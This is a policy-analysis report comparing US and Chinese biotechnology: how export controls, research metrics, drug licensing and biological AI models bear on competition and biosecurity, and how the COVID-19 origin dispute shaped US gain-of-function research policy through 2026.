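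A new factory for the most advanced chips costs well over $10 billion, while WuXi Biologics' plant in Singapore, which is very large for the drug industry, cost $1.4 billion. Companies can also build drug plants in smaller steps. WuXi runs several reactors of 2,000 to 4,000 liters side by side instead of one tank holding more than 20,000 liters, and adds more reactors as needed. This makes it easier for new competitors, including American ones, to enter the industry.

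Bulk biotechnology products have low profit margins and are cheapest to make in enormous steel tanks, which China already has. A Western company would have to spend heavily to enter a market with little profit. Subsidies modeled on the CHIPS Act therefore make more sense for these products than for businesses that already attract private investors.

China can copy some biotechnology products faster than others. Its companies have caught up in ordinary sequencing and are catching up in DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. They have found it harder to enter the markets for specialized resins and high-end filters, partly because Western firms hold the patents and partly because a drug maker that changes its process may need to prove to regulators that the new process is safe. NSCEB accepts that controls on biotechnology equipment would probably delay China less than controls on chip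 equipment. It says much of the value in biotechnology lies in people, data, intellectual property and industrial processes, which export controls cannot easily contain.

Much of what biologists and factory technicians know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and could not fully write it down. Such skill is hard to acquire by stealing documents, but also hard to withhold once another country has trained its own workers. Li Ge, who founded WuXi in 2000, earned his doctorate at Columbia University and helped start the research at an American biotechnology company, which became WuXi's first client. According to Fluegel and Corvino, WuXi has no important technology that its rivals lack. They attribute much of its success to well-trained Chinese scientists and technicians, who often cost half as much as Western ones, or less. They think the electric-car maker BYD, which succeeded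 through manufacturing skill and low costs, is a better comparison than TSMC.

Biotechnology and chipmaking both require tacit skill, though to different degrees. The main difference is that China has already trained a large biotechnology workforce but still cannot buy the best lithography machines.

The science is also more open than in semiconductors. The largest public databases of genetic sequences are in Western countries and mostly allow researchers anywhere to use them, though they restrict sensitive human data. China controls its own databases much more tightly. NSCEB rightly sees this as an unfair advantage for China, but closing Western databases now would not take back the data Chinese researchers have already downloaded.

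Chinese scientists also produce much of the new knowledge themselves. NSCEB found that their share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, rose from 13% in 2010 to 60% in 2023, while the American share fell from 45% to 7%. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but a change this large is hard to explain by copying alone.

The trade in new drugs has changed direction too. Groenewegen-Lau (2025) told a congressional commission in *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems* that licensing deals from China to the West had reached a record $41.5 billion. He said the deals matched Western companies that needed new drugs to replace those losing patent protection with Chinese companies that were short of money. *The next tech war?* (Lee) reports official Chinese figures of $60 billion for cross-border deals in the first quarter of 2026 alone.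 FDD regards this trade as a threat because American companies buy cheaper, state-supported Chinese discoveries instead of those of American start-ups. On either view, China now has its own inventions to sell, so the "steal" step fits it less well than it once did.

### What would settle the disagreement

NSCEB compares biotechnology to the semiconductor industry but admits that the comparison has limits. When discussing export controls, it calls biotechnology "very different" from chips and says controls should be "surgical" because suppliers are spread around the world. It is more willing to restrict investment and Chinese suppliers broadly because it expects those measures to do less damage to American industry. FDD has fewer reservations and complains that Washington has not made full use of procurement bans, investment reviews and export controls.

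Fluegel and Corvino reject the comparison with TSMC. They doubt that targeting individual companies, a habit Washington learned from AI, suits a firm without a special technology. Gong (2026), in *Caught in the Middle*, objects that the United States has used similar economic weapons against biotechnology firms whose interests differ from one another's and from Beijing's. BGI and WuXi AppTec responded very differently to American pressure, and she thinks treating them alike could push Chinese companies closer to their government.

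There is also some doubt about how well export controls worked for chips. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert commentary, argues that controls on chips and other hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. NSCEB claims only that the controls slowed China down, so both could be right. But if controls only delayed China in an industry with real chokepoints, supporters should expect a shorter delay in biotechnology.

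If the United States and its allies withheld an important input and Chinese companies went several years without an adequate substitute, the critics would have to concede that denial can work. Specialized resins would be the best test, and Fluegel already accepts that they give the West real leverage. If Chinese producers replaced the input within a year or two, defenders should give up that control, as NSCEB itself recommends for controls that no longer work. The warning about dependence needs different evidence, such as how long American hospitals could manage if one Chinese starting material stopped arriving. Estimating that requires information about stocks and alternative suppliers, not just market share.

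### Why the difference matters for safety

Export controls on chips can slow a rival's AI development because training the largest models takes many advanced chips. Biological knowledge and data are much easier to pass on, and some biological AI models are small enough that a chip shortage would be only a minor obstacle. The equipment has also become cheap. According to NSCEB, sequencing a human genome costs less than $1,000, down from hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s, and a DNA synthesizer costs tens of thousands of dollars.

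Denying a state technology therefore slows it less in biotechnology than in chips, and hardly affects a person acting alone. A ban on exports to China does not restrict someone in the United States who wants to cause an outbreak, but checks on orders of synthetic DNA apply to that person as well as to foreign buyers. The 2025 trial of novices suggests that lack of laboratory skill is another obstacle, but that does not depend on which country leads in biotechnology.

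Unlike a chip, an infectious agent can spread back to the country that released it and cause harm there. The United States and China therefore share an interest in preventing outbreaks, which has no equivalent in their contest over chips. If a Chinese laboratory improves its safety, Americans are safer too, even if the laboratory also becomes a stronger competitor.

That common interest has limits. A government might think it could protect its own people with a vaccine, and some agents, such as anthrax, do not normally pass from person to person. Others could be aimed at an enemy's crops. According to NSCEB, the State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs despite the international ban, so the danger to themselves has not stopped them. The department also believes some Chinese research may violate the ban, though FDD, which is otherwise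 very critical of Beijing, thinks the Chinese army is probably not developing such weapons at present.

The chip comparison is most useful for safety when applied to supplies. FDD points out that China is a major producer of key ingredients in the drugs used against anthrax, plague and tularemia, which the United States treats as bioterrorism threats. Drug stockpiles and factories outside China would help in responding to an attack, whoever carried it out, and to a natural outbreak, when every country might want the same drugs at once.

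## How the gap between the United States and China is measured

The case for subsidizing American biotechnology, or for denying technology to China, depends partly on which country is ahead. NSCEB's assessment has become more pessimistic. In December 2025, its *The Future of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) described China as in "prime position to challenge" a historical American lead. The National Law Review's *NSCEB Assesses Future of U.S.-China Biotechnology Competition* (2025) quotes a stronger phrase about the same paper, "China's emerging lead". Two months later, the chair and vice chair wrote in NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) that "the United States is losing". Yet in January 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had written that no country was better placed to lead than the United States, though it also warned that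 gradual progress would not be enough (CNAS, 2025).

There is data to support each of these views, because the usual measures count quite different things.

### Papers and patents

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) runs the best-known count of scientific papers. For each technology, it counts how many of the most-cited 10% of papers over five years came from each country. In the 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, China led in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. One of its three gains was genetic engineering, where the United States had held a narrow lead. The first edition, which the US State Department funded, still had the United States ahead in vaccines, according to the South China Morning Post's *China leads US in global competition for key emerging technologies, study finds*.

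ASPI describes its tracker as a measure of research effort, which may indicate a country's future strength, rather than of its current technology. The count favors countries with many scientists, who also tend to cite colleagues at home, and it misses work that companies keep to themselves. In synthetic biology, China had nearly 350 top-cited papers in 2023 and the United States had 41, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. But SCSP's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) lists synthetic biology among the fields the United States leads, and gives American private companies as one of the reasons. Both could be right if much of the American strength is in companies that publish little.

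*The tale of two cities* (2026), a set of studies by the American health-innovation organization Cure, compares the ten institutions in each country that publish the most biomedical research. The two groups now publish about the same number of papers, but the American papers have more influence on average. On a citation score where 1.0 is the average for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, the American papers average 2.38 and the Chinese papers 1.82. The difference is largest in cell therapy (3.62 against 1.91), which includes treating cancer with re-engineered immune cells. In RNA medicines and AI drug discovery, China publishes more but the American papers still score higher. Ten institutions per country is a small sample, however, and one of the Chinese institutions, Tsinghua University, already scores 2.37.

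Patents are a weaker measure. China's biopharmaceutical patents have risen by more than 300% in a decade, according to *China's Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. But a growth rate doesn't show how many patents China started with, and in a simple count, a patent for a small change to an old drug counts as much as one for a new kind of treatment. Patents that a company has also obtained abroad would be more informative, since a company is unlikely to pay for protection in a country where it expects no business.

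ITIF also estimates that about 30% of the world's top academic researchers in the sector worked in China between 2019 and 2023, compared with 27% in the United States and 12% in Europe. The estimate leaves out scientists in companies.

### Clinical trials and the drug pipeline

In 2009, China had 1% of the clinical trials started worldwide. By 2025 its share was 32%, just behind the United States at 35%, according to figures from the data company IQVIA cited by Cure. For cancer drugs, China's share was 39%. Starting a trial is a more practical sign of progress than publishing a paper, because someone has decided that a drug is worth the cost of testing in people. But a small early trial counts the same as a late one with thousands of patients, and trials are counted by where they take place, which may not be where the drug was invented.

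China's advantage is clearest in speed and cost. Cure reports that Chinese developers get from early discovery to an application for human trials 50–70% faster than the rest of the world, and that the first phase of trials costs 50–60% less. Part of the evidence comes from a foundation report based on a roundtable funded by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, whose members would benefit from faster and cheaper trials at home. That is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages, but the trial counts support the general finding.

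The drug pipeline is the set of drugs that companies are developing but cannot yet sell. Chinese drugs make up roughly a third of new compounds entering the American pipeline, according to Cure, which also repeats a projection that they will make up 35% of US drug approvals by 2040. Such counts depend on how the database records ownership, because a drug that a Chinese company discovers and sells the rights to an American one could be counted under either country. Most drugs in development also fail, so a large share of the pipeline may not become a large share of useful medicines.

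Regulators' approvals come later in the process and are better evidence of success. China approved 38 innovative drugs in the first half of 2026, including 11 that were first-in-class, meaning that they worked in a new way, according to Yicai's *China's Outbound Licensing of Innovative Drugs in First Half* (2026). Xinhua's *Value of China's innovative drug out-licensing deals hit new high in H1* (2026) reports that domestic companies developed 31 of the 38. Foreign companies developed the other seven, so at least four of the first-in-class drugs must have been Chinese.

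### Drugs licensed out of China

In a licensing deal, a company sells the right to develop, make or market its drug, usually in particular countries. The widely repeated figure of about $136 billion for China's deals with foreign companies in 2025 comes from PharmCube, a Chinese data company, according to Caixin's *Chinese Drugmakers Strike Record $136 Billion in Cross-Border Licensing Deals* (2026). China's drug regulator put the total for the first half of 2026 at nearly $110 billion, from 81 deals, according to The Standard's *China innovative drug out-licensing deal value reaches new high* (2026).

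Other totals differ because they cover different deals. PharmaSource's *China Biopharma Out-Licensing Surges to Record $137.7B in 2025* (2026) uses PharmCube's figures for Greater China, which includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. IQVIA's *Biopharma M&A mid-year 2026 update* (2026) leaves out partnerships focused on AI.

| Count | Period | Total value | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PharmCube, China | 2024 | $51.9 billion | 94 |
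| PharmCube, China | 2025 | $135.7 billion | 157 |
| PharmCube, Greater China | 2025 | $137.7 billion | 186 |
| Chinese drug regulator | January–June 2026 | nearly $110 billion | 81 |
| IQVIA | January–June 2026 | $92 billion | not given |

Buyers pay very little of this money when they sign. The headline value also includes later payments that depend on the drug passing trials, winning approval or selling well. Valencia's *China's Out-Licensing Deals Bear Fruit in 2025*, written for PharmCube itself, puts upfront payments for 2025 at $7.0 billion, or about 5% of the total. Since most drugs fail, the sellers will probably never receive most of the rest.

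Larger deals also explain nearly all of the growth in 2026. Eighty-one deals in six months is about the same rate as 157 in a year, but the average value rose from about $860 million to almost $1.4 billion. A few huge deals can change the average a lot. AstraZeneca agreed to pay up to $18.5 billion for experimental weight-loss drugs from CSPC, a Chinese company, according to The Financial Express' *China biotech licensing boom to hit record in 2026 as pipeline swells* (2026). That one deal was more than a third of the roughly $49 billion that PharmCube had counted by mid-February. Sellers have also become more demanding. An analyst quoted in BioSpace's *No longer a bargain pool, Chinese biotechs command higher premiums* says China is no longer the "bargain basement".

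The licensing totals show that experienced buyers want Chinese drugs, but they don't measure the gap between the two countries because there is no American figure to compare them with. According to IQVIA, 40% of the drugs that large drug companies licensed in 2025 came from China. Some officials in Washington want to screen such deals.

### What happens when the weights change

Composite indices combine several measures to offset the weaknesses of any one. The best known in biotechnology is the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, which covers 25 countries. The index scores each measure from zero for the country with the lowest value to one for the country with the highest, with the others placed proportionally in between. It then combines the results into nine "pillars", multiplies each by a weight and adds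 them up.

| Pillar | Weight | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 25% | Staff of the largest research companies; high-quality papers |
| Pharmaceutical production | 20% | Patents |
| Genetic engineering | 15% | Papers; notable milestones |
| Vaccine research | 15% | Papers; COVID-19 vaccines developed or in trials |
| Economic resources | 10% | Public and private funding |
| Agricultural technology | 5% | Genetically modified crops |
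| Security | 5% | Ability to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats |
| Global role | 2.5% | Membership of international bodies; treaty violations |
| Regulation | 2.5% | Ease of approval for gene editing |

Rosenbach and colleagues ranked the United States slightly ahead of China in biotechnology, but concluded that, of the five fields they studied, this was the one in which China had the most immediate chance of overtaking the United States. They used mostly 2023 data and warned against treating the ranking as conclusive.

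Some of the index's labels are misleading. "Pharmaceutical production", for example, counts patents rather than drug output. The index also relies partly on ASPI, whose paper counts are among the data for three pillars that carry 55% of the weight. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *US still ahead of China in tech race but gaps are quickly closing* suggests that Belfer and ASPI disagree because Belfer also counts funding, which favors the United States. Funding can explain only part of the disagreement in biotechnology, where it has a tenth of the weight.

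The effect of weights is easier to see in Cure's survey, which has published scores for each area. In June 2026, Cure asked 117 senior Americans in industry and universities to compare the two countries on 35 points, grouped into six areas. A country won a point if most respondents chose it, and the two countries shared any point that was too close to call.

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
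| Scientific discovery | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Clinical development | 0 | 7 |
| Technology transfer | 5 | 0 |
| Capital and commercialization | 5 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 6 |
| Talent | 5 | 0 |

These scores add up to 18.5 for the United States and 16.5 for China, or about 53% and 47% of the points available, although Cure prints the total as 19 to 16. Clinical development counts for more than talent in this total only because Cure asked seven questions about it and five about talent.

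If all six areas count equally, the same answers give the United States a larger lead, 58% to 42%. Someone worried about drug shortages might instead give clinical development and the supply chain a quarter of the weight each, and divide the other half equally among the remaining four areas. With those weights, the same answers put China ahead by 56% to 44%.

Because discovery is a tie, the result depends on whether technology transfer, capital and talent together outweigh clinical development and the supply chain. In Cure's version they do, by 15 questions to 13, so the United States wins. If Cure had asked two more questions about supply chains and China had won both, the result would have been a draw.

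The scoring also hides how many people agreed, since a bare majority and a unanimous vote earn the same point. SCSP's own Tech Scorecard avoids part of the problem. It rates both countries from 1 to 5 in five categories but gives no overall score, because that would mean assuming how important each category is. Experts must still judge how much weight to give the measures within each category.

### Biological AI models

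Rankings of countries in biotechnology provide little information about biological AI models, and the figures that developers announce are hard to compare. The figure that gets the most attention is the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. BioMap, a company in Beijing, reported 100 billion parameters for its protein model xTrimoPGLM. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion. The DNA model Evo 2 has 40 billion.

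By this measure China is narrowly first. But parameters are only one part of what goes into a model, and training compute, the number of calculations used in training, also depends on how much data the developer runs through it. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

BioMap reported training its model on about 1 trillion units of protein data, which implies about 6 × 10²³ calculations. Evo 2 trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, nearly four times as many. EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10²⁴ for ESM3. Evo 2 therefore ranks first by training compute, ESM3 second and BioMap's model last, the reverse of their order by number of parameters.

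Neither order shows which model is most capable. DNA models and protein models are used for different tasks, and much of a genome does not code for proteins. Capability also depends on the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from that data as a safeguard, which limits what the model learned about them regardless of its size.

Larger models don't always do better, even on the same task. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, compares models' predictions about the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. On its main test of models without task-specific training, the version of Meta's ESM-2 with 650 million parameters does slightly better than the version with 15 billion. Size may help more with other tasks, such as designing new proteins, but this result is a good reason not to infer a national lead from parameter counts.

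Counting models by country has several problems. ESM3 comes in three sizes, which a database could list as one model or three, and a small model for a single type of protein may count as much as Evo 2. Models built by international teams are difficult to assign to one country. If developers publish a model's weights, as Evo 2's did, laboratories in both countries can use it, so a lead in building such models gives much less of an advantage in using them.

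Independent tests are more useful. In CASP, a long-running contest in predicting protein structures, the organizers set problems whose answers are not yet public, so teams cannot train on them. Researchers can test design models by making the proposed molecules and checking whether they work. A convincing comparison between the United States and China would run leading models from both countries on the same tests, using problems chosen by someone other than the developers. It would also need to report results separately for each task, since one country might be better at predicting structures and the other at designing drugs.

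### Whether the United States is falling behind

NSCEB's warning is most convincing as a claim about trends. China has gained in highly cited papers, trial starts and licensing, and 72% of Cure's respondents thought it was improving faster than the United States. ITIF thinks China could reach its goal of leading the world in biopharmaceutical innovation within a decade if present trends continue. That is a big assumption, especially for measures that started near zero, but few of the available trends favor the United States.

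The evidence that the United States has already fallen behind is more mixed. The country trails China in the number of highly cited papers, in the speed and cost of early drug development and, according to Cure's respondents, in supply chains. It still leads in the average influence of papers from its top institutions and, in the respondents' view, in capital and talent. Of the respondents, 76% said that the United States was ahead but that China was closing fast. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fluegel similarly concludes that the United States and its partners have a strong position in biomanufacturing but that their advantage is shrinking.

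Cure thinks China has become very good at turning science into medicines, while the United States remains better at the science itself. One senior American drug executive at its roundtable said that China still lacks a deep commitment to curiosity-driven basic research. The citation scores offer some support for this view. American institutions also work much more closely with industry. They write 9.0% of their biomedical papers with a company scientist, compared with 3.3% for the Chinese institutions, and the difference has barely changed since 2020.

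However, these respondents have their own interests. Nearly half work in universities, and 81% of all respondents chose restoring federal research funding as a top priority. They are also judging China mostly from outside. If China is weak in first discoveries, it should produce few first-in-class drugs, yet its regulator approved several domestic ones in six months. A fairer test would trace each first-in-class drug approved in the United States, Europe or Japan to the laboratory that discovered it, and see whether China's share rises over the next few years.

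NSCEB's June 2026 scorecard tracks government action, which is a less direct measure of results. The commission notes that China's government investment funds peaked in 2021 at about 1,800 announced funds, with fundraising goals of more than $1.5 trillion across key industries, not only biotechnology. These goals show what officials want to pay for, but they are weaker evidence of what officials spent or whether the spending worked.

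### Which measures bear on security

Most of these figures are about commercial medicine. If Chinese companies start more cancer trials than American ones, American companies may lose sales, but the United States does not become worse at detecting outbreaks. *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) quotes Edita Hamzic of the consulting firm GlobalData, who attributes the American response to concern about competitiveness and technological leadership rather than to China's scientific ability alone.

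Drug factories would help in an emergency, and so would some other commercial strengths. A country that can enroll patients quickly for a cancer trial could probably also test a new vaccine quickly. American strength in RNA medicines is relevant too, since some of the first COVID-19 vaccines used RNA. These are good reasons to look at trials and manufacturing, but they do not justify treating every licensing deal as a change in the balance of biodefense.

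The security pillar of Belfer's index directly measures protection against biological threats, but it has only 5% of the weight, half as much as funding. The pillar's scores come from the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first in the world when COVID-19 had already killed more than 700,000 Americans. A high score therefore does not guarantee a good response.

Better measures of biodefense would include how long a country takes to notice an unusual infection and how soon it can produce the first million doses of a new vaccine. Measures of dangerous capability would cover what a person with a given level of skill could do with a particular model, and whether anyone would stop them. A paper count would miss a secret weapons program because it includes only published research. A model that helped someone cause an outbreak would be equally dangerous whether it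 came from the leading country or the one in second place.

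## How the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shaped US biosafety policy

NSCEB and SCSP linked biological threats to China mainly through industry and trade. Many more people had already made that link because of COVID-19, since one explanation for the pandemic is a laboratory accident in Wuhan, China. Nobody has proved that explanation, but it has strongly influenced US rules on dangerous research, including an executive order in May 2025 and the policy that followed in July 2026.

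### The evidence on the origin

Many scientists think the virus passed from animals to people at Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live wild mammals. In *Science* in 2022, Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known connection to it. Most positive swabs came from the side of the market where traders sold live mammals. In 2024, Alexander Crits-Christoph and colleagues reported in *Cell* that swabs from one stall contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread it.

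But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the live mammals were gone before investigators took samples. Doctors at first looked for patients with a link to the market, so they may have missed cases elsewhere. The virologist Jesse Bloom found that the swabs with the most raccoon-dog material were not the ones with the most virus. An infected shopper could also have brought the virus there.

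The case for a laboratory accident is circumstantial. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had a large collection of bat coronaviruses, while the bats that carry the closest known relatives of the pandemic virus live more than 1,000 kilometers from Wuhan. In 2018 the institute joined EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, in a research proposal that included work on a genetic feature the pandemic virus also has. The Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called the match a "smoking gun" at a hearing in July 2026 (Gungor, 2026, *Anthony Fauci repeatedly invokes Fifth Amendment at contentious COVID-19 US Senate hearing*). However, nobody has shown that the scientists did the work anyway or that they had a virus similar enough to become the pandemic one. Other coronaviruses have acquired similar features naturally.

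"Laboratory accident" can mean that scientists altered a virus and it escaped, or that someone caught an unaltered virus while collecting or studying samples. A ban on altering viruses would prevent only the first kind of accident. Almost all US intelligence agencies think nobody genetically engineered the pandemic virus, and all reject the idea that it was a biological weapon.

US intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 had a natural origin or came from a laboratory accident. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies favor a natural origin, with low confidence. The FBI favors a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the Energy Department does so with low confidence. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when, after reassessing existing evidence, it judged a research-related origin more likely. It had low confidence in that judgement and still considered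 both explanations plausible. One other agency had not reached a conclusion. Low confidence means that the information is too fragmentary or uncertain to support a firm judgement, so the number of agencies on each side is weak evidence about the origin.

The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favored a natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details about animals in the markets, and records of research and safety at Wuhan's laboratories. One member resigned before publication, and three others had their names taken off the report.

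New material released in 2026 did not settle the dispute over the virus's origin. In June the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents that she said linked US-funded research, the Wuhan institute and Anthony Fauci, former head of the government's infectious disease institute. Nobody had independently verified the documents, according to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026). Gabbard's office also cited whistleblowers who said analysts had faced retaliation for supporting the laboratory explanation (*Gabbard Drops Bombshell, Claims Fauci Funded Wuhan Research Where COVID Originated*, NDTV Profit, 2026). If the whistleblowers are right, the earlier assessments deserve less trust, but that would not show where the virus came from.

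### From EcoHealth to the executive order

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, gave grants to EcoHealth for years. EcoHealth passed roughly $600,000 of that money to the Wuhan institute between 2014 and 2019 for joint work. The first Trump administration ended the grant for this work in April 2020. NIH later restored it without the Wuhan institute, which had failed to provide laboratory notebooks and other records. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services barred the institute from receiving its funding for ten years.

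A House subcommittee with a Republican majority then investigated EcoHealth. At a hearing in May 2024, members of both parties criticized its president, Peter Daszak, for late reports and poor supervision of the work in Wuhan. The Biden administration suspended EcoHealth's federal funding that month and, in January 2025, barred the organization and Daszak from receiving any for five years. These actions were the main US break with Wuhan, and both parties supported them.

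The parties disagreed much more about what the investigation showed. In December 2024, the Republican majority concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory. Yet the inquiry found no evidence linking Fauci to wrongdoing, according to CityNews' *Anthony Fauci again faces questions from Senate Republicans about pandemic origins* (2026). Much of the argument about Fauci concerns the meaning of "gain-of-function" research. Broadly, the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Fauci has said that when he denied that his institute had funded such research in Wuhan, he was using a narrower definition, limited to especially risky work on viruses that might cause a pandemic.

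In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding certain pathogen research by foreign organizations in "countries of concern". President Trump relied on that law in his order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order names China as an example of such a country, and an accompanying fact sheet adds Iran.

The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries of concern and in any other country with inadequate oversight. It also required them to stop funding other life-science research there that could reasonably threaten public health, safety or security. Inside the United States, it called for suspending federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House wrote a new policy.

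The order interrupted another set of rules. A policy from 2024 on research with potentially dangerous results was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump ordered its replacement one day earlier and gave officials 120 days to write the new version. These were the order's main deadlines:

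| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop funding dangerous research in countries of concern | Immediately | NIH issued its first notice on 7 May 2025 |
| Revise the rules on ordering synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Missed; NIH announced its requirements in November 2026 |
| Replace the 2024 policy | 2 September 2025 | Missed by more than ten months |
| Write a strategy for research without federal money | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026 the government still planned to have a working group explore the options |

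### The policy in late 2026

The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could produce certain results, such as an agent that spreads more easily or resists treatment, and could seriously harm society. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules had concentrated on a limited list of pathogens. The new approach can cover unlisted pathogens, but it leaves scientists more to judge for themselves.

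The policy divides federally funded research roughly as follows:

| Research | Can it receive federal money? |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research in any country | No |
| Research that might meet that definition | Yes, if an independent body recommends it after checking that it does not |
| Any life-science research in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or person elsewhere abroad | No |
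| Potentially threatening research in another country with inadequate oversight | Only after an assessment of the risk and the institution's oversight |

The new policy is stricter on China than the order, which restricted research there only if it was dangerous. It makes even a harmless diabetes study in a Chinese laboratory ineligible for federal money, though it allows some potentially dangerous work in the United States after review. The policy is more lenient than the order toward other countries with weak oversight, where the order told agencies to end funding for research that posed a threat.

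The same distinction applies to AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that work done entirely on computers, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves "an entity of concern". The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed that way. Whether the policy restricts purely computational work therefore depends on who takes part rather than on how dangerous the design might be.

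The enforcement rules are strict as written. Scientists must attest in writing whether a proposal could count as dangerous, and the independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. If dangerous results emerge unexpectedly, the scientist must stop and notify officials within 24 hours. A university can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over violations. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment, so a university that gives a false certification could be sued for defrauding the government.

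The new policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body. It lists both 120 and 180 days for their detailed guidance, which would mean a deadline of either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date and keeps projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until both the body and the guidance exist. It is unclear whether agencies met the October and November dates. By July 2026, scientists with flagged projects had already gone more than a year without lasting rules.

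A separate proposal deals more directly with ordinary laboratory accidents. NIH's existing biosafety guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards, including unmodified disease agents, and took comments until 19 October. Laboratories would have to report every incident at the two highest containment levels, even a possible exposure, according to NIH's comparison of the rules (NIH, 2026). The proposal would therefore cover a case in which a worker caught an unaltered virus from a sample. The draft would apply only to institutions with NIH support.

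### How concern about laboratories became a grievance against China

Concern about gain-of-function research began before COVID-19, and the earlier debate was mainly about American laboratories. In 2014, US government laboratories discovered that they had mishandled anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. The government then paused funding for some experiments on influenza and other viruses until 2017.

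After 2020 the debate shifted to research in Wuhan. NIH had paid for some of it, so critics could blame American health officials as well as China. Congress could not make the Wuhan institute hand over its records, but it could subpoena Anthony Fauci and investigate EcoHealth Alliance. Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026) describes the anger many conservatives already felt toward Fauci over lockdowns and masks.

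These grievances gave some politicians who usually dislike regulation a reason to support more of it. Paul sponsored the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an independent board able to block federal funding for dangerous life-science research. In June 2025, Representative Tim Burchett, another Republican, introduced the *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a short, two-section bill to turn Trump's order into law. In the order, Trump promised to keep the United States "the global leader in biotechnology", so the order's supporters could present safety and competition with China as a single goal.

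Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the origin of the virus, though less than the hearings might suggest. In an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023, 66% of Americans, including 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats, thought it definitely or probably true that the virus came from a laboratory in China. Someone can believe in a laboratory accident without wanting stricter rules at home, but the belief was common in both parties, which helps explain why cutting off Wuhan was politically easy.

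The dispute made joint work with Chinese laboratories harder to defend. Even where the rules allow a collaboration, a university risks an investigation, a hostile hearing or the loss of its funding if officials decide it misjudged the arrangement. Cooperation was already declining before the dispute. Between 2017 and early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14. Some official cooperation has continued, and in December 2024 the two governments renewed their science agreement for five years, in a narrower form.

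### Whether the new rules make research safer

Supporters can point to the strictest US rules on dangerous gain-of-function research in many years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such research. Universities that receive federal life-science money must also report this research when someone else pays for it. A Republican administration probably would not have gone this far if the pandemic had started somewhere with no connection to China.

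The rules still leave a large gap, because a company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow them. The administration says Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research. Many microbiologists object that the definition is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said it would make outbreaks harder to prepare for, and in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, one of the society's officials said the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* similarly said the 2025 order contained promising ideas but threatened research that protects Americans. The policy does allow medical countermeasures, so its effect depends largely on how the review body treats them.

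Critics can also argue that the government has been much tougher on foreign grants than on dangerous research. In May 2025 NIH stopped American universities from passing grant money to foreign partners in the usual way. From 2022 to 2024 it had awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year to projects with foreign components, and the average for 2025 and 2026 was 38% lower, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. One suspended project was an Italian engineer's device for treating arthritis. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said he wanted to make sure "a Wuhan situation never happens again", but most of this research did not involve dangerous viruses.

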